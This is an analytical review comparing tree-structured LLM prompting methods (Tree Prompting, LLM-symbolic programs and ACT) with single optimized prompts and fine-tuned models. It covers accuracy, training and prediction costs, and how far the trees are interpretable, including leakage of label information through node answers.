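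A well-chosen few-shot prompt can be about as accurate as a tree or fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues tried 1,000 few-shot prompts per dataset on GPT-2 XL, which is twice the size of GPT-2 Large. The best prompts scored 92.6% on SST2, 86.0% on SUBJ and 87.5% on MPQA, averaging 88.7%, compared with 73.5% for a typical prompt. On the same three datasets, a single tree with GPT-2 Large averages 88.2% and fine-tuning averages 88.1%. The 88.7% is optimistic because the best prompts were picked after their scores were known, and only one of the 1,000 prompts did that well on SST2. Choosing a prompt by its accuracy on labelled examples would usually give a slightly worse one, but it would still need only one call per text. Much of a tree's lead over a random prompt may therefore be available without a tree.

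### A tree of GPT-J prompts against GPT-3

Morris and colleagues also claim that a tree can make a small model perform as well as a much larger one. They compared boosted trees of instruction prompts against GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) on four datasets.

| Model and method | FPB | MR | IMDB | SST2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, one instruction | 39.6 | 82.7 | 75.6 | 90.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-3, optimized prompt | 57.2 | 77.4 | 86.6 | 82.4 | 75.9 |
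| GPT-2 Small, boosted trees | 71.4 | 77.5 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J, boosted trees | 80.2 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 89.9 |

GPT-J with boosted trees has the best score on every dataset, but the comparison gives it several advantages. The first GPT-3 prompt used no labelled data, while the trees used the training sets. The trees could also run up to 40 prompts on a text, while GPT-3 ran one. The comparison doesn't include GPT-3 with a tree, with a vote over several prompts, or with the best instruction chosen using labelled data.

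More than half of GPT-J's 18-point lead over the plain GPT-3 instruction comes from FPB, the financial news dataset. One reason may be that a prompt without labelled data contains no information about how common each label is. In another experiment, a greedy ensemble scored exactly 61.8% on FPB with two different GPT-2 models, which suggests that it gave every sentence the most common label. If so, both GPT-3 prompts did worse than always choosing that label would. A tree is less likely to score this low because its leaves predict the majority label.

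Nearly all of GPT-J's lead comes from labelled data and repeated calls rather than from the tree's branches. With one random few-shot prompt, GPT-J averaged 70.0% on these four datasets, about the same as GPT-3 with an instruction. Boosting the few-shot prompts without a tree raised the average to 88.5%, and boosted trees reached 89.1%.

The result for GPT-2 Small is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper says GPT-2 Small beats GPT-3 on FPB and MR and is slightly worse on IMDB and SST2. That is true only when GPT-3 uses the optimized prompt, and even then the lead on MR is 0.1 points. GPT-2 Small scores 5 points lower on MR and 10 lower on SST2 than GPT-3 with the plain instruction. The optimized prompt is a poor baseline for those two datasets because the search made GPT-3 worse on both. With the better of the two prompts for each dataset, GPT-3 averages 79.3%, slightly above GPT-2 Small's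 78.9%.

### Fine-tuned models beside ACT

The comparison with fine-tuning in the ACT paper is fairer because every method had the same training texts. Grari and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a 2019 model with a similar design. Both have at most a few hundred million parameters. The table compares them with GPT-4.1 Mini, the strongest of the four models in the main ACT experiments, and with ACT's average over all four. For each dataset, the ACT figures come from the setting with the best average.

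| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | One prompt, GPT-4.1 Mini | ACT, GPT-4.1 Mini | ACT, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis accounts | 90.3 | 89.8 | 61.2 | 82.3 | 72.8 |
| Bank customers who leave | 71.7 | 72.3 | 52.8 | 68.7 | 65.2 |
| Spam | 99.5 | 99.3 | 95.7 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Attempts to bypass safety rules | 98.4 | 99.6 | 93.6 | 98.8 | 93.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.2 | 92.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 95.1 |
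| *Average* | 90.0 | 90.7 | 79.8 | 89.1 | 85.1 |

Grari and colleagues describe ACT as competitive with these models, which is reasonable for four of the five tasks when ACT uses GPT-4.1 Mini. RoBERTa and ACT differ by one or two texts on each of the spam and safety-rule tasks, and the 3.6-point gap on the bank data could be due to chance. But on the tuberculosis accounts, both fine-tuned models lead ACT by more than 7 points, and lead the ACT average by 17. XGBoost, which fits boosted trees to word weights, also scored 83.0% there without a language model.

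A larger answering model closes one of these gaps. With the full GPT-4.1 and 20 rounds of revision, a depth-3 ACT tree reached 72.5% on the bank data, level with RoBERTa, and 81.8% on the tuberculosis accounts, still 8 points behind. More training data did not close that gap either. A depth-8 tree with GPT-4.1 Mini scored 81.4% on the larger set of 1,994 accounts. The paper gives no fine-tuned result for that set, and the larger test set has a different balance of patients, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

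Fine-tuning has an advantage on a task like this because it can adjust the weight of many weak clues at once, such as a dozen symptoms that are each slightly more common in one group. In a depth-4 tree, a patient's account passes through at most four yes-or-no questions, and each question can combine only a few symptoms.

Film reviews are the only task where ACT clearly beats fine-tuning, but a single prompt to GPT-4.1 Mini also does. ACT scores 0.6 points higher than that prompt, or about four reviews out of 600. The 600 training reviews may be too few for a smaller model to catch up through fine-tuning.

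### The accuracy advantage that remains

In these results, a tree is much more accurate than a single prompt only when the labels depend on patterns particular to the dataset. On such tasks, a small fine-tuned model does at least as well as a tree and sometimes much better. A tree therefore makes sense only for tasks of this kind, when someone wants readable questions or cannot fine-tune and host a model.

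The gain over a single prompt on such tasks may persist as models improve, because a plain prompt still contains no information about the dataset. On the tuberculosis accounts, a plain prompt scored 63.3% with GPT-4.1 Nano, 61.2% with Mini and 62.2% with the full model, so the more capable models did no better.

A single prompt with many more labelled examples would be a stronger baseline. DSPy's prompts held at most eight, and the experiments did not include a prompt with all 600 training accounts, although current models accept inputs that long. Such a prompt would be expensive to run, because the model would have to process the examples again for every new patient unless the provider cached the result. But it would test whether building a tree from the labelled examples gives more accurate predictions than putting them all in the prompt.

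Tests with larger training sets give some evidence that ACT trees are more accurate than shorter optimized prompts. With 7,766 training emails and 2,725 test emails, GPT-4.1 Nano scored 98.2% with prompts from either DSPy or TextGrad and 99.5% with a depth-3 ACT tree, or about 49 errors compared with 14. When one label is rare, a gap of a few points in accuracy can hide more serious differences. On the full bank dataset, where about a fifth of customers leave, both optimized prompts had an F1 score of zero with GPT-4.1 Nano because they never correctly identified a customer who left. ACT's best F1 score with the same model was only 12.4, also too low to be useful. With Gemma 3 4B, the F1 scores were 2.4 for TextGrad, 33.2 for DSPy and 40.6 for ACT.

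### What training costs

For SST2, filling Tree Prompting's table of answers with a pool of 40 prompts and 67,350 texts requires 2,694,000 calls. Made one after another at a tenth of a second each, these calls would take about three days, or 31 days with a pool of 400 prompts. The calls are independent, so a program can run many at once.

Few-shot prompts make each call longer. Xu and colleagues report that an SST2 example takes about 19 tokens, and they put 16 examples from each class into a prompt. At that length, the 2.7 million calls would process about 1.7 billion tokens, nearly all of them repeated examples. But each of the 40 prompts starts the same way for every text, so a system that caches its computation for that opening would process only about 51 million tokens of new text.

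Avoiding fine-tuning does not necessarily save computation. As a rule of thumb, one training step on a text takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs of the model. Three passes through the data would therefore take the equivalent of about nine runs per text, while a pool of 40 prompts takes 40 runs per text, usually on longer inputs. However, Tree Prompting needs much less memory than fine-tuning the same model, and it works without access to the weights. It also does not need all the data. Fitting the tree to 10,000 of the SST2 texts would reduce the number of calls to 400,000 and still leave enough examples for a small tree.

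For ACT, Grari and colleagues published the cost of training on the 600 tuberculosis accounts, using models hosted on Microsoft's Azure service.

| Method | GPT-4.1 Nano | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | $0.80 (64.5%) | $2.30 (65.8%) | $17.76 (64.8%) |
| DSPy | $1.85 (68.7%) | $7.92 (64.5%) | $37.10 (68.2%) |
| ACT, depth 3, 10 rounds | $1.09 (66.9%) | $3.09 (77.3%) | $19.08 (80.2%) |
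| ACT, depth 3, 20 rounds | $2.02 (67.2%) | $5.58 (76.2%) | $36.11 (81.8%) |

The figures in brackets are test accuracies. GPT-4.1 Mini with 10 rounds is the best value for ACT, since it costs about $2 more than Nano and scores 10 points higher. Another 10 rounds nearly double the price and barely change accuracy. The full model with 20 rounds costs $33 more and adds 4.5 points. That may be worth paying once for a classifier that will run for years, although each later prediction also costs more.

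The paper ranks the methods by accuracy divided by cost, which favours TextGrad with the two smaller models. This measure is misleading because random guessing, which is free, would get an infinite score. It also divides accuracy, which matters for every prediction, by a one-time cost.

The same table appears to have the wrong unit for tokens. It lists 55.18 hundred tokens for the $1.09 run, or about 5,500, which is too few for even one call for each of the 600 accounts. Another table in the paper lists 5.52 million for the same configuration, so the unit should be hundreds of thousands. Even with that correction, the two tables differ for DSPy with GPT-4.1 Nano, listing 15.3 million and 12.2 million tokens.

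Most of ACT's training cost comes from its many short yes/no calls. Showing the writing model up to 50 examples of each kind instead of 5 raised the total cost of a depth-3 tree by only 5%. The cost should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of training texts. With 60,000 accounts of similar length, a depth-3 tree with 10 rounds would cost around $110 with GPT-4.1 Nano and $1,900 with the full GPT-4.1.

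These figures don't include the cost of labelling the training texts, which trees also need, just as fine-tuning does. If an expert has to read each text, labelling 600 of them could easily cost more than any training run in the table.

### What each prediction costs

The cost of running a finished classifier depends first on the number of calls per text.

| Classifier | Calls per text |
|---|---|
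| Fine-tuned model | 1, to a small model |
| Single prompt | 1 |
| ACT, depths 2 to 4 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| LLM-symbolic program | mostly 3 or fewer |
| Tree Prompting, one tree | 6.2 to 8.9 |
| Tree Prompting, boosted trees | 32 to 36 |

The ACT figures are averages for each dataset. The spam dataset requires the fewest questions and the bank dataset the most. On film reviews, a depth-3 tree with 10 rounds uses an average of 1.97 questions and is no more accurate than a single prompt. The tree may cost less than twice as much, because the single prompt in that experiment has the model write out its reasoning, and providers usually charge more for output text than for input text.

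A tree can save tokens if its instructions are long. Suppose a set of rules has N tokens in total and a complete tree with D levels divides them evenly among its 2ᴰ − 1 nodes. One input passes through D nodes, so the number of rule tokens on its path is

N · D / (2ᴰ − 1)

With 1,500 tokens of rules and four levels, each of the 15 nodes has 100 tokens and a path reads 400. A single prompt would read all 1,500. But each node also has to read the input again. If the input has L tokens, the totals are

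tree: N · D / (2ᴰ − 1) + D · L

single prompt: N + L

For a 300-token input, the tree reads 400 + 1,200 = 1,600 tokens and the single prompt reads 1,800, so the tree saves about a ninth. For a 500-token input, the tree reads 2,400 tokens and the single prompt reads 2,000. A two-level tree reads fewer tokens than the single prompt only when the rules are more than 3 times as long as the input. For a four-level tree, the rules must be more than about 4.1 times as long.

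This favours LLM-symbolic programs on tasks like DT-Hard, where an input is one short line and the rules take up several, but not on long documents. The formula also assumes that the rules divide evenly without repetition, whereas the published DT-Hard program repeats rules at several nodes. Wang and colleagues argue that a program can reduce the compute needed for prediction because each input uses only a few branches with simpler prompts. Their argument accounts for the rules but not for the compute used to read the input again.

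Their measured times are averages over the nine text tasks, with GPT-3.5 answering the prompts.

| Method | Search time | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| APO | 271 s | 0.08 s |
| APE | 271 s | 0.11 s |
| PromptAgent | 221 s | 0.11 s |
| LSP | 233 s | 0.13 s |
| OPRO | 258 s | 0.14 s |
| Tree Prompting, adapted | 302 s | 0.34 s |

LSP takes about as long as a single optimized prompt, although its programs often need two or three calls in sequence. If each call took as long as a single prompt, LSP's 0.13 seconds would allow only one or two. Shorter instructions may explain part of the difference. The adapted version of Tree Prompting takes two and a half to four times as long as the single prompts, roughly as expected for several calls in a row.

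Grari and colleagues measured the running time and token use of ACT, TextGrad and DSPy on the tuberculosis accounts, using Gemma 3 4B on one GPU. TextGrad needed the least compute because it uses one short prompt. ACT took about as long as DSPy but used fewer tokens, since DSPy's worked examples make its single prompt long. A tree can therefore use fewer tokens than a few-shot prompt even when it makes three calls, but not fewer than a short instruction.

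A cheaper model could answer some of the nodes. FrugalGPT, a 2023 method that Morris and colleagues compare to a tree that branches to only one side, runs a sequence of models and stops as soon as an answer seems reliable. If a small model costs 1 unit per call, a large one costs 20, and the small model settles 80% of the texts, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units per text, a quarter of the cost of using the large model for everything. A tree of prompts could similarly use a small model for concrete questions and a larger one for questions that need judgement, but the main designs use one model to answer every node in a tree.

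## Whether the structure is easier to inspect than a single prompt

A single prompt is at least as easy to read as a tree of prompts, and it is often shorter. Wang and colleagues call a learned prompt inherently interpretable because it is in natural language. An ordinary optimized prompt also meets that standard, so any advantage a tree has must come from its branches rather than its readable wording.

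A fair comparison would therefore give both classifiers the same questions. The five questions in the tuberculosis tree would fit into one prompt as rules. The prompt could begin, "If the patient coughs up blood or has lost weight, check for blood together with fever or intense fatigue. If that is also present, answer TB." A person could work through either version by hand, and both rely on a language model to read the patient's account. The papers that introduced Tree Prompting, LLM-symbolic programs and ACT do not make this comparison for either accuracy or ease of inspection.

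In the tree, ordinary code applies the routing rules, so the label always follows from the recorded answers. The single prompt only gives the rules as instructions, and the model may follow them in order, skip some or judge the account as a whole. If the model returns only "TB", nobody can tell which it did.

### Checking a decision

For the patient who reported coughing blood, the tree's log contains two answers and a label, while the log of a single prompt may contain only the label. The tree's log is also quick to read. In the depth-3 trees that Grari and colleagues trained on the tuberculosis accounts with 10 rounds of revision, the average path has 2.35 questions of about 92 characters each, or about 216 characters in total.

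A recorded answer can still be vague. The root question joins blood and weight loss with "or", so a "yes" doesn't show which of them the model found. ACT allows up to two "and"s or "or"s in a question, so one question can combine three conditions. If "or" joins all three, seven of the eight combinations of present and absent conditions produce the same "yes". Grari and colleagues observe that datasets with longer questions tend to have shorter paths, because one question can cover several features. This reduces the number of model calls, but part of the decision then happens inside the node, where the path doesn't record it.

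A reviewer can also answer the questions by hand and compare the results with the model's answers. A depth-3 tree gives about 1,410 answers on the 600 training accounts, which would take about four hours to check at ten seconds each. Checking a sample takes less time, and if the reviewer agrees with the model on 95 of 100 answers at one node, the true rate of agreement is probably between 89% and 98%. The comparison also shows which nodes the errors occur at. With a single prompt that returns only a label, a reviewer can count wrong diagnoses but can't tell which rule the model misapplied.

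Someone can replace a bad question without affecting most of the tree. Suppose 12% of accounts reach the question about severe pain. A new question there cannot change the path of the other 88%, as long as the model gives the same answer each time it is run on the same prompt. Only the accounts that reach the node need another run, although the leaves below it may need new labels. In a single prompt, editing one rule changes the model's input for every account, so all the results need checking again. The tree loses this advantage at the root, since every account passes through it.

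Finally, a patient can contest an answer. Suppose the patient says the account is wrong and they never coughed up blood. The account doesn't mention weight loss either, so a clerk can change the root's answer to "no" and follow the other branch. The questions there concern fever with swollen lymph nodes and an itchy or runny nose. The account mentions nasal congestion, which is similar to a runny nose but not the same, so the correction may lead to another disputable answer. With a single prompt, the clerk could correct the account and run it again, but would get only a new label. Grari and colleagues add that the right to contest a decision means little unless an institution provides a way to use it.

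### Recording every answer in one call

Much of this does not require separate calls. A single prompt could have the model answer all five questions in a fixed format, and code could then apply the branches. The log would contain every answer, including answers to questions the tree would have skipped, and the model would read the account only once.

The model could also produce the label itself, and a program could then check whether the label follows from the answers. If 30 of 1,000 labels do not, the model broke the rules in at least 3% of cases. The other 970 do not prove that the model followed the rules, because it may have chosen the label first and given answers to match.

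Separate calls make the model less likely to fit its answers to a label. The root prompt in ACT contains a question and an account but doesn't mention tuberculosis, so the model isn't told which label its answer will support. It could guess, since coughing up blood suggests only a few diseases, but asking five medical questions in one prompt would make guessing easier and let earlier answers influence later ones. LLM-symbolic programs lack this protection because the model chooses among the final labels at every node. Trees in Tree Prompting that use class names as answers lack it for the same reason.

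The case for a tree is therefore strong when compared with a single prompt that returns only a label, but much weaker when compared with one that records every answer and leaves the branching to code. The remaining difference is that the tree asks each question in a separate prompt. One could measure how much this matters by running the same questions separately and together, then counting the answers that change.

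### People applying the learned rules

Among the papers on the main designs, only Wang and colleagues ran a user study. They define an interpretable model as one whose rules a person can understand and apply without prior knowledge of the subject. To test this, they showed Palworld images and a diagram of a learned classifier to people with no background in machine-learning research, and asked them to identify the creatures. The classifiers were LLM-symbolic programs with rules written by GPT-4V, and ProtoTrees, whose nodes contain image patches instead of words.

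People using the written rules averaged 90.36%, compared with 72.74% for those using ProtoTree. The table lists these scores beside the classifiers' own accuracy.

| Task | ProtoTree | People using ProtoTree | LSP | People using LSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire 1 | 100.0 | 83.3 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| Fire 2 | 62.7 | 50.0 | 90.0 | 70.0 |
| Dragon 1 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Dragon 2 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 |
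| Electric 1 | 100.0 | 83.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Electric 2 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Water 1 | 61.7 | 37.5 | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| *Average* | 84.3 | 72.7 | 95.7 | 90.4 |

On average, people scored 5 points below the program and 12 points below ProtoTree. On three tasks they did better than the program whose rules they were using, presumably because they detected the features more reliably than the answering model did.

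Wang and colleagues do not state how many people took part. The published averages and spreads would fit two people who each labelled one image of every creature. On Water 1, for example, a score of 75% with a spread of 25 points would fit one person getting all four images right and the other getting two. The 80% for Electric 2 does not fit a task with four creatures, but the older test set for that task seems to have had five. If this reading is correct, each person labelled 27 images per method, and together they got 48 of 54 right with the written rules and 38 of 54 with ProtoTree. A ten-answer difference between the methods, based on two people, is encouraging but far from conclusive.

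The study also doesn't test whether branches help. ProtoTree is also a tree, so the comparison is mainly between words and image patches. The results include no condition in which people worked from a single optimized prompt, the same rules without branches, or no rules at all. Without that last condition, it is hard to know how much people learned from the diagrams. Wang and colleagues sent participants "the original image datasets" but do not say whether these included labelled examples, which would have let people learn to recognize the creatures without the diagrams.

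ProtoTree is also a weak baseline in its published form. The example tree for Water 1 has 31 tests and 32 leaves, and 21 of the leaves have the same label, Kelpsea. Many tests make no difference, because every leaf below them has the same label. Merging those branches would leave 11 tests and give the same predictions. Wang and colleagues argue that the patches are also misleading, since many miss the important part of the creature and some branches test only the background. Merging would not fix that, but it would make the diagram simpler.

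The study also scored people on how often they identified the creature correctly, whereas a test of simulatability would score how often they predicted the model's output, even when it was wrong. The program averaged 95.7% and its readers 90.4%, so if both saw the same images, they could have agreed on anywhere between 86% and 95% of them. For ProtoTree, the possible range is 57% to 88%. Publishing each person's answers next to the program's would show how often they agreed.

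To isolate the effect of the structure, a study would need to give at least two groups the same rules, one as a tree and the other as a written list. Participants could predict the classifier's output, including its mistakes, and look for a rule that researchers had deliberately made wrong. Reliably detecting a difference between 80% and 90% accuracy would take about 200 independent answers per group, and more if each person gave many answers.

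### Evidence from ACT

Grari and colleagues report no user study. They base their claim that the trees are interpretable on the length of the questions and paths, their own inspection of the trees, and a comparison with medical sources. Questions average 78 to 155 characters, depending on the dataset, and the average path has at most 3.1 questions. A decision therefore takes little time to read, but this brevity does not establish that readers would answer the questions as the model does or could predict its output.

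To compare ACT's questions with medical sources, Grari and colleagues collected symptoms of tuberculosis from the World Health Organization, Britain's National Health Service and a review of research on diagnosis. Coughing up blood, fever, weight loss, swollen lymph nodes and fatigue appear in both. Shortness of breath and severe pain appear only in ACT's questions, while chest pain, headache, increased sweating and loss of appetite appear only in the medical sources.

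Grari and colleagues suggest that symptoms such as loss of appetite may be missing because the dataset does not contain them. But both patients in their example, one with tuberculosis and one without, report loss of appetite. It is more likely missing because it is too common in both groups to separate them.

The comparison is useful because a medically absurd question would be a warning sign. But a doctor could check the rules in a single prompt the same way. The comparison also covers only the wording of the questions, so its result would be the same even if the model answered half of them wrongly.

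### Nodes that explain little

In some trees, a person can read the prompt at a node without learning why the model answered as it did. This is clearest with few-shot nodes, where each answer is another guess at the label. Morris and colleagues concede that these nodes are hard to interpret.

Instructions make nodes easier to read than few-shot prompts do, and the trees that Morris and colleagues present as examples of interpretability use instructions. But the main accuracy comparison, on 13 datasets, used few-shot prompts, so a user who wants readable nodes can't assume the accuracy reported there.

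Instructions can also repeat the classification task. In the example tree for the Emotion dataset, the root question is whether a tweet's emotion is love, and a lower question is whether it is anger. Both are final labels, and the tree works by elimination. Neither label is more specific than the other, although Morris and colleagues describe the lower questions as more granular.

One tweet in the dataset is about going from hopeless to hopeful in the company of someone who cares, and its label is sadness. A path through this tree might record that the tweet expresses neither love nor anger, but it would not show whether the hopelessness, the hope or the person who cares influenced the model's answers. Objecting to the answer about love would amount to disputing the label. A question about whether the writer describes losing something or someone would give a reader a more specific answer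 to dispute.

An example tree for film reviews uses ten instruction prompts with "positive" and "negative" as the possible answers, so every node classifies the review as one or the other. The path shows the order in which the tree used the prompts and the answer each one returned. This is useful for debugging because it can reveal that one wording is unreliable, but it doesn't show the reviewer the reasons for any of the answers.

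ACT can even produce a node whose question does not name the class, because it keeps its neutral starting question if no revision achieves a lower impurity. A program could easily exclude that starting question from the final choice, but questions that ask for the label in other words would be harder to exclude, though a second model or a person could screen for them.

When every answer along a tree's path is a guess at the final label, a person gains little from tracing the path, so the tree is no easier to inspect than a single prompt. This is not a reason to prefer the single prompt, which also produces the label directly.

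Boosted trees create a different problem because there is no single path to read or contest. An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 3 can contain 700 tests and 800 leaves, and each prediction is a sum of 100 leaf values. A reviewer can still check the answers to the 40 or so underlying prompts, but following their combined effect by hand is impractical, and one optimized prompt would be easier to inspect. The simplest solution is to use one tree. In the 2023 experiment, this lowered average accuracy by less than 2 points, which is a reasonable loss if someone intends to read the result.

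### Whether the words determine the behaviour

Even a clear and specific rule may not determine what the classifier does, because the result depends on how the model applies it. Wang and colleagues tested this by training programs with one model and running them with another. The results for DT-Hard are the most informative because its inputs are short, unambiguous lines of symbols. The table shows accuracy, and guessing would be expected to score 25%.

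| Rules from | Applied by GPT-3.5 | Applied by Gemini 1.0 Pro | Applied by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89.8 | 72.7 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75.5 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4 | 74.5 | 57.7 | 99.5 |

GPT-4 applied its own rules almost perfectly. With the same rules, GPT-3.5 got about a quarter of the answers wrong and Gemini more than two fifths. Someone who had read the rules and checked them against GPT-4's output would have had a badly mistaken idea of what the other two models would do with them. (The 89.8 for GPT-3.5 is the preprint's figure, which the ICLR version did not update in this table.)

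The rules may be complete, in which case the weaker models failed to follow them, or they may have gaps or ambiguities that GPT-4 happens to resolve correctly. A person could find out which by applying the written rules to the eight possible inputs on paper. If the person got all eight right, the wording would be sufficient. If not, GPT-4's score would depend on something that isn't in the text.

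Wang and colleagues conclude that the programs are generally interpretable across models. This holds for transfers to a stronger model, where GPT-4, applying rules learned by GPT-3.5 and Gemini, scored only about 2 points lower than those models did with their own rules. But over all six transfers, accuracy on DT-Hard averages 74.5%, compared with 90.0% when each model applied its own rules. The bird tasks are weak evidence either way. On Waterthrush, programs scored about 60% whether or not the model changed, but with two species that is not far above guessing, so accuracy could not have dropped much.

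A single prompt has the same weakness, since its effect also depends on the model. But a tree makes the effects of changing the model easier to locate. A program can run each node's question on the same texts with both models and count how many answers differ. A reviewer can then concentrate on the questions where the answers changed. With a single prompt, the comparison shows only which labels changed.

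An example in the ACT paper hints that a node's answers can depart from the wording of its question even during training. In the traced tuberculosis node, the first revised question named high fever as one of the severe symptoms to look for. Yet the writing model found high fever among the tuberculosis patients who got a "no", and only mild complaints, such as an itchy or runny nose, among the sinusitis patients who got a "yes".

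If those summaries are accurate, the answering model contradicted the plain meaning of the question in both directions, but the writing model attributed the errors to the question. This is weak evidence, because nobody seems to have checked the summaries against the accounts. But it points to a flaw in the procedure, because ACT's feedback cannot distinguish a bad question from a good question that the model answered badly.

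The film-review question about cell phones may also have been useful because the model's answers reflected something else, such as the tone of the review. Suppose phones play a significant part in 1% of the films, and every review of those films is positive. If the model answered the question literally, the split would lower the impurity of a balanced set only from 0.500 to 0.495. A search would be unlikely to choose the question unless the node was low in the tree, where it handles few reviews. Someone could check by reading the reviews that got a "yes" and looking for phones.

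Wang and colleagues answer the objection that each node is opaque by pointing out that human perception is not interpretable either, since nobody fully understands how the brain turns signals into concepts. People accept a medical checklist even though the doctor who ticks the box for coughing blood cannot describe the neural process behind the tick. The comparison is fair up to a point, but people trust such checklists partly because a second doctor reading the same account usually ticks the same boxes. For a tree of prompts, that agreement has to be measured at each node.

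### Hidden information about the label

A node may give the right label for a reason unrelated to its question. The same problem affects concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks in which each unit of one layer represents a named concept, such as the colour of a bird's wing. The rest of the network is supposed to predict the label from those concepts alone. But a unit's value can also carry information about the label that is unrelated to the named concept, which is called leakage. The classifier then appears to rely on wing colour when it is actually using that other information.

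A worked example shows how this could happen in a tree. Suppose a node has 100 patients with tuberculosis and 100 with sinusitis, and 40 in each group report a headache. An accurate answer to a question about headaches would be useless, leaving the impurity at 0.50. Now suppose that for a random 30% of patients, the model ignores the question and answers "yes" if the account sounds like tuberculosis, and that this impression is right 80% of the time. The number of "yes" answers is then

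tuberculosis: 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52

sinusitis: 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 34

The impurity falls to 0.483, so the question now appears to separate the groups. A reader of the finished tree would wrongly conclude that headaches help distinguish the two diseases in this data.

Training makes the problem worse because it selects questions by how well the model's answers separate the labels. If two questions are equally uninformative, CART will select the one whose answers leak more information about the label. Testing accuracy on new patients won't reveal the problem, since the leaked information improves those predictions too.

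Checking answers by hand can reveal it, but an overall error rate is not enough. In the example, 15% of the answers are wrong, which could pass for ordinary noise. But among patients without a headache, the model wrongly answers "yes" for 24% of those with tuberculosis and 6% of those with sinusitis. If the errors were unrelated to the label, the two rates would be about equal. A reviewer should therefore compare error rates between labels, and preferably answer the questions without knowing the diagnosis.

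Yes/no answers limit how much hidden information can be passed on. Precise numerical scores in a concept bottleneck model can carry a good deal of it, whereas three binary answers allow only eight combinations. But the limit offers little protection in binary classification, because a single yes/no answer can be enough to reveal the label.

Some evidence also suggests that leakage is not inevitable. The concept tree in the ACT comparison is a form of concept bottleneck. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it did no better than chance on film reviews, although the same model labelled nearly all of them correctly with a single prompt. If the model's overall judgement of a review had strongly influenced how it marked the concepts, the tree should have done much better. That run may have been faulty, but the average over four models was also low. Marking concepts selected in advance may leak less than training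 that searches for the question that best predicts the label.

An LLM-symbolic program shows every rule and branch, but it doesn't show whether the model used the rules to reach its answer. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they claim that these programs fully reveal their decision process, whereas concept-based methods reveal only part of it. The same gap between the visible structure and what the model actually uses allows leakage in concept bottleneck models. It may be even wider in an LLM-symbolic program, because the model gives a final label at each node and can rely on prior knowledge whenever the rules are unclear. IL-Bench makes this harder by hiding the real names of the species and creatures, so that the model can't apply most of its prior knowledge.

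### Testing the reason for an answer

A researcher can test a node directly by changing only the feature that its question names. For the headache question, the researcher could take 100 accounts without a headache, add a sentence that reports one, and count how many answers change from "no" to "yes". Deleting the mention of a headache from accounts that have one should change answers from "yes" to "no". The researcher could also add other signs of serious illness, such as weight loss, which should not affect the answer. In the worked example, the first test would reveal the 30% of cases in which the model ignores the question, because their answers would mostly stay the same.

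This test suits a tree particularly well because each node has a stated feature and a binary answer, so the correct result of every edit is known in advance. With a single prompt that returns only a diagnosis, removing the headache might correctly leave the diagnosis unchanged because other rules still apply. The researcher would have to work out the right diagnosis for each edited account before interpreting the result. None of the papers on the main designs reports such a test, though it would need only a few hundred short calls per node.

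A single prompt can also produce an explanation. The plain prompts in the ACT experiments had the model reason step by step before giving its label, and this text may mention the blood, the fever and the fatigue in order. Grari and colleagues object that nobody can verify such free-form reasoning. One difficulty is that a model can write a plausible argument for an answer it reached in another way, so the argument may be unsound even when the label is correct.

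DSPy, one of the prompt-optimization tools in those experiments, collects worked examples by having the model reason about training texts and keeping the cases in which the final answer is correct. This filter improves predictions, but it doesn't check whether the reasoning is true. A line of reasoning that cites the wrong symptom but arrives at the right diagnosis passes the filter and can then appear in the prompt as an example to follow.

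Node answers in a tree are open to a similar objection, since a bare "yes" gives no reason. One improvement would be to have the model quote the sentence that supports its answer. A program could search the account for that sentence, which would catch invented symptoms. It could then delete the sentence and repeat the question. If the answer stayed "yes" and nothing else in the account supported it, the quotation was not the reason for the answer. The same procedure would work for a single prompt that returned an answer and a quotation for each question, although deleting a sentence there could change several answers at once.
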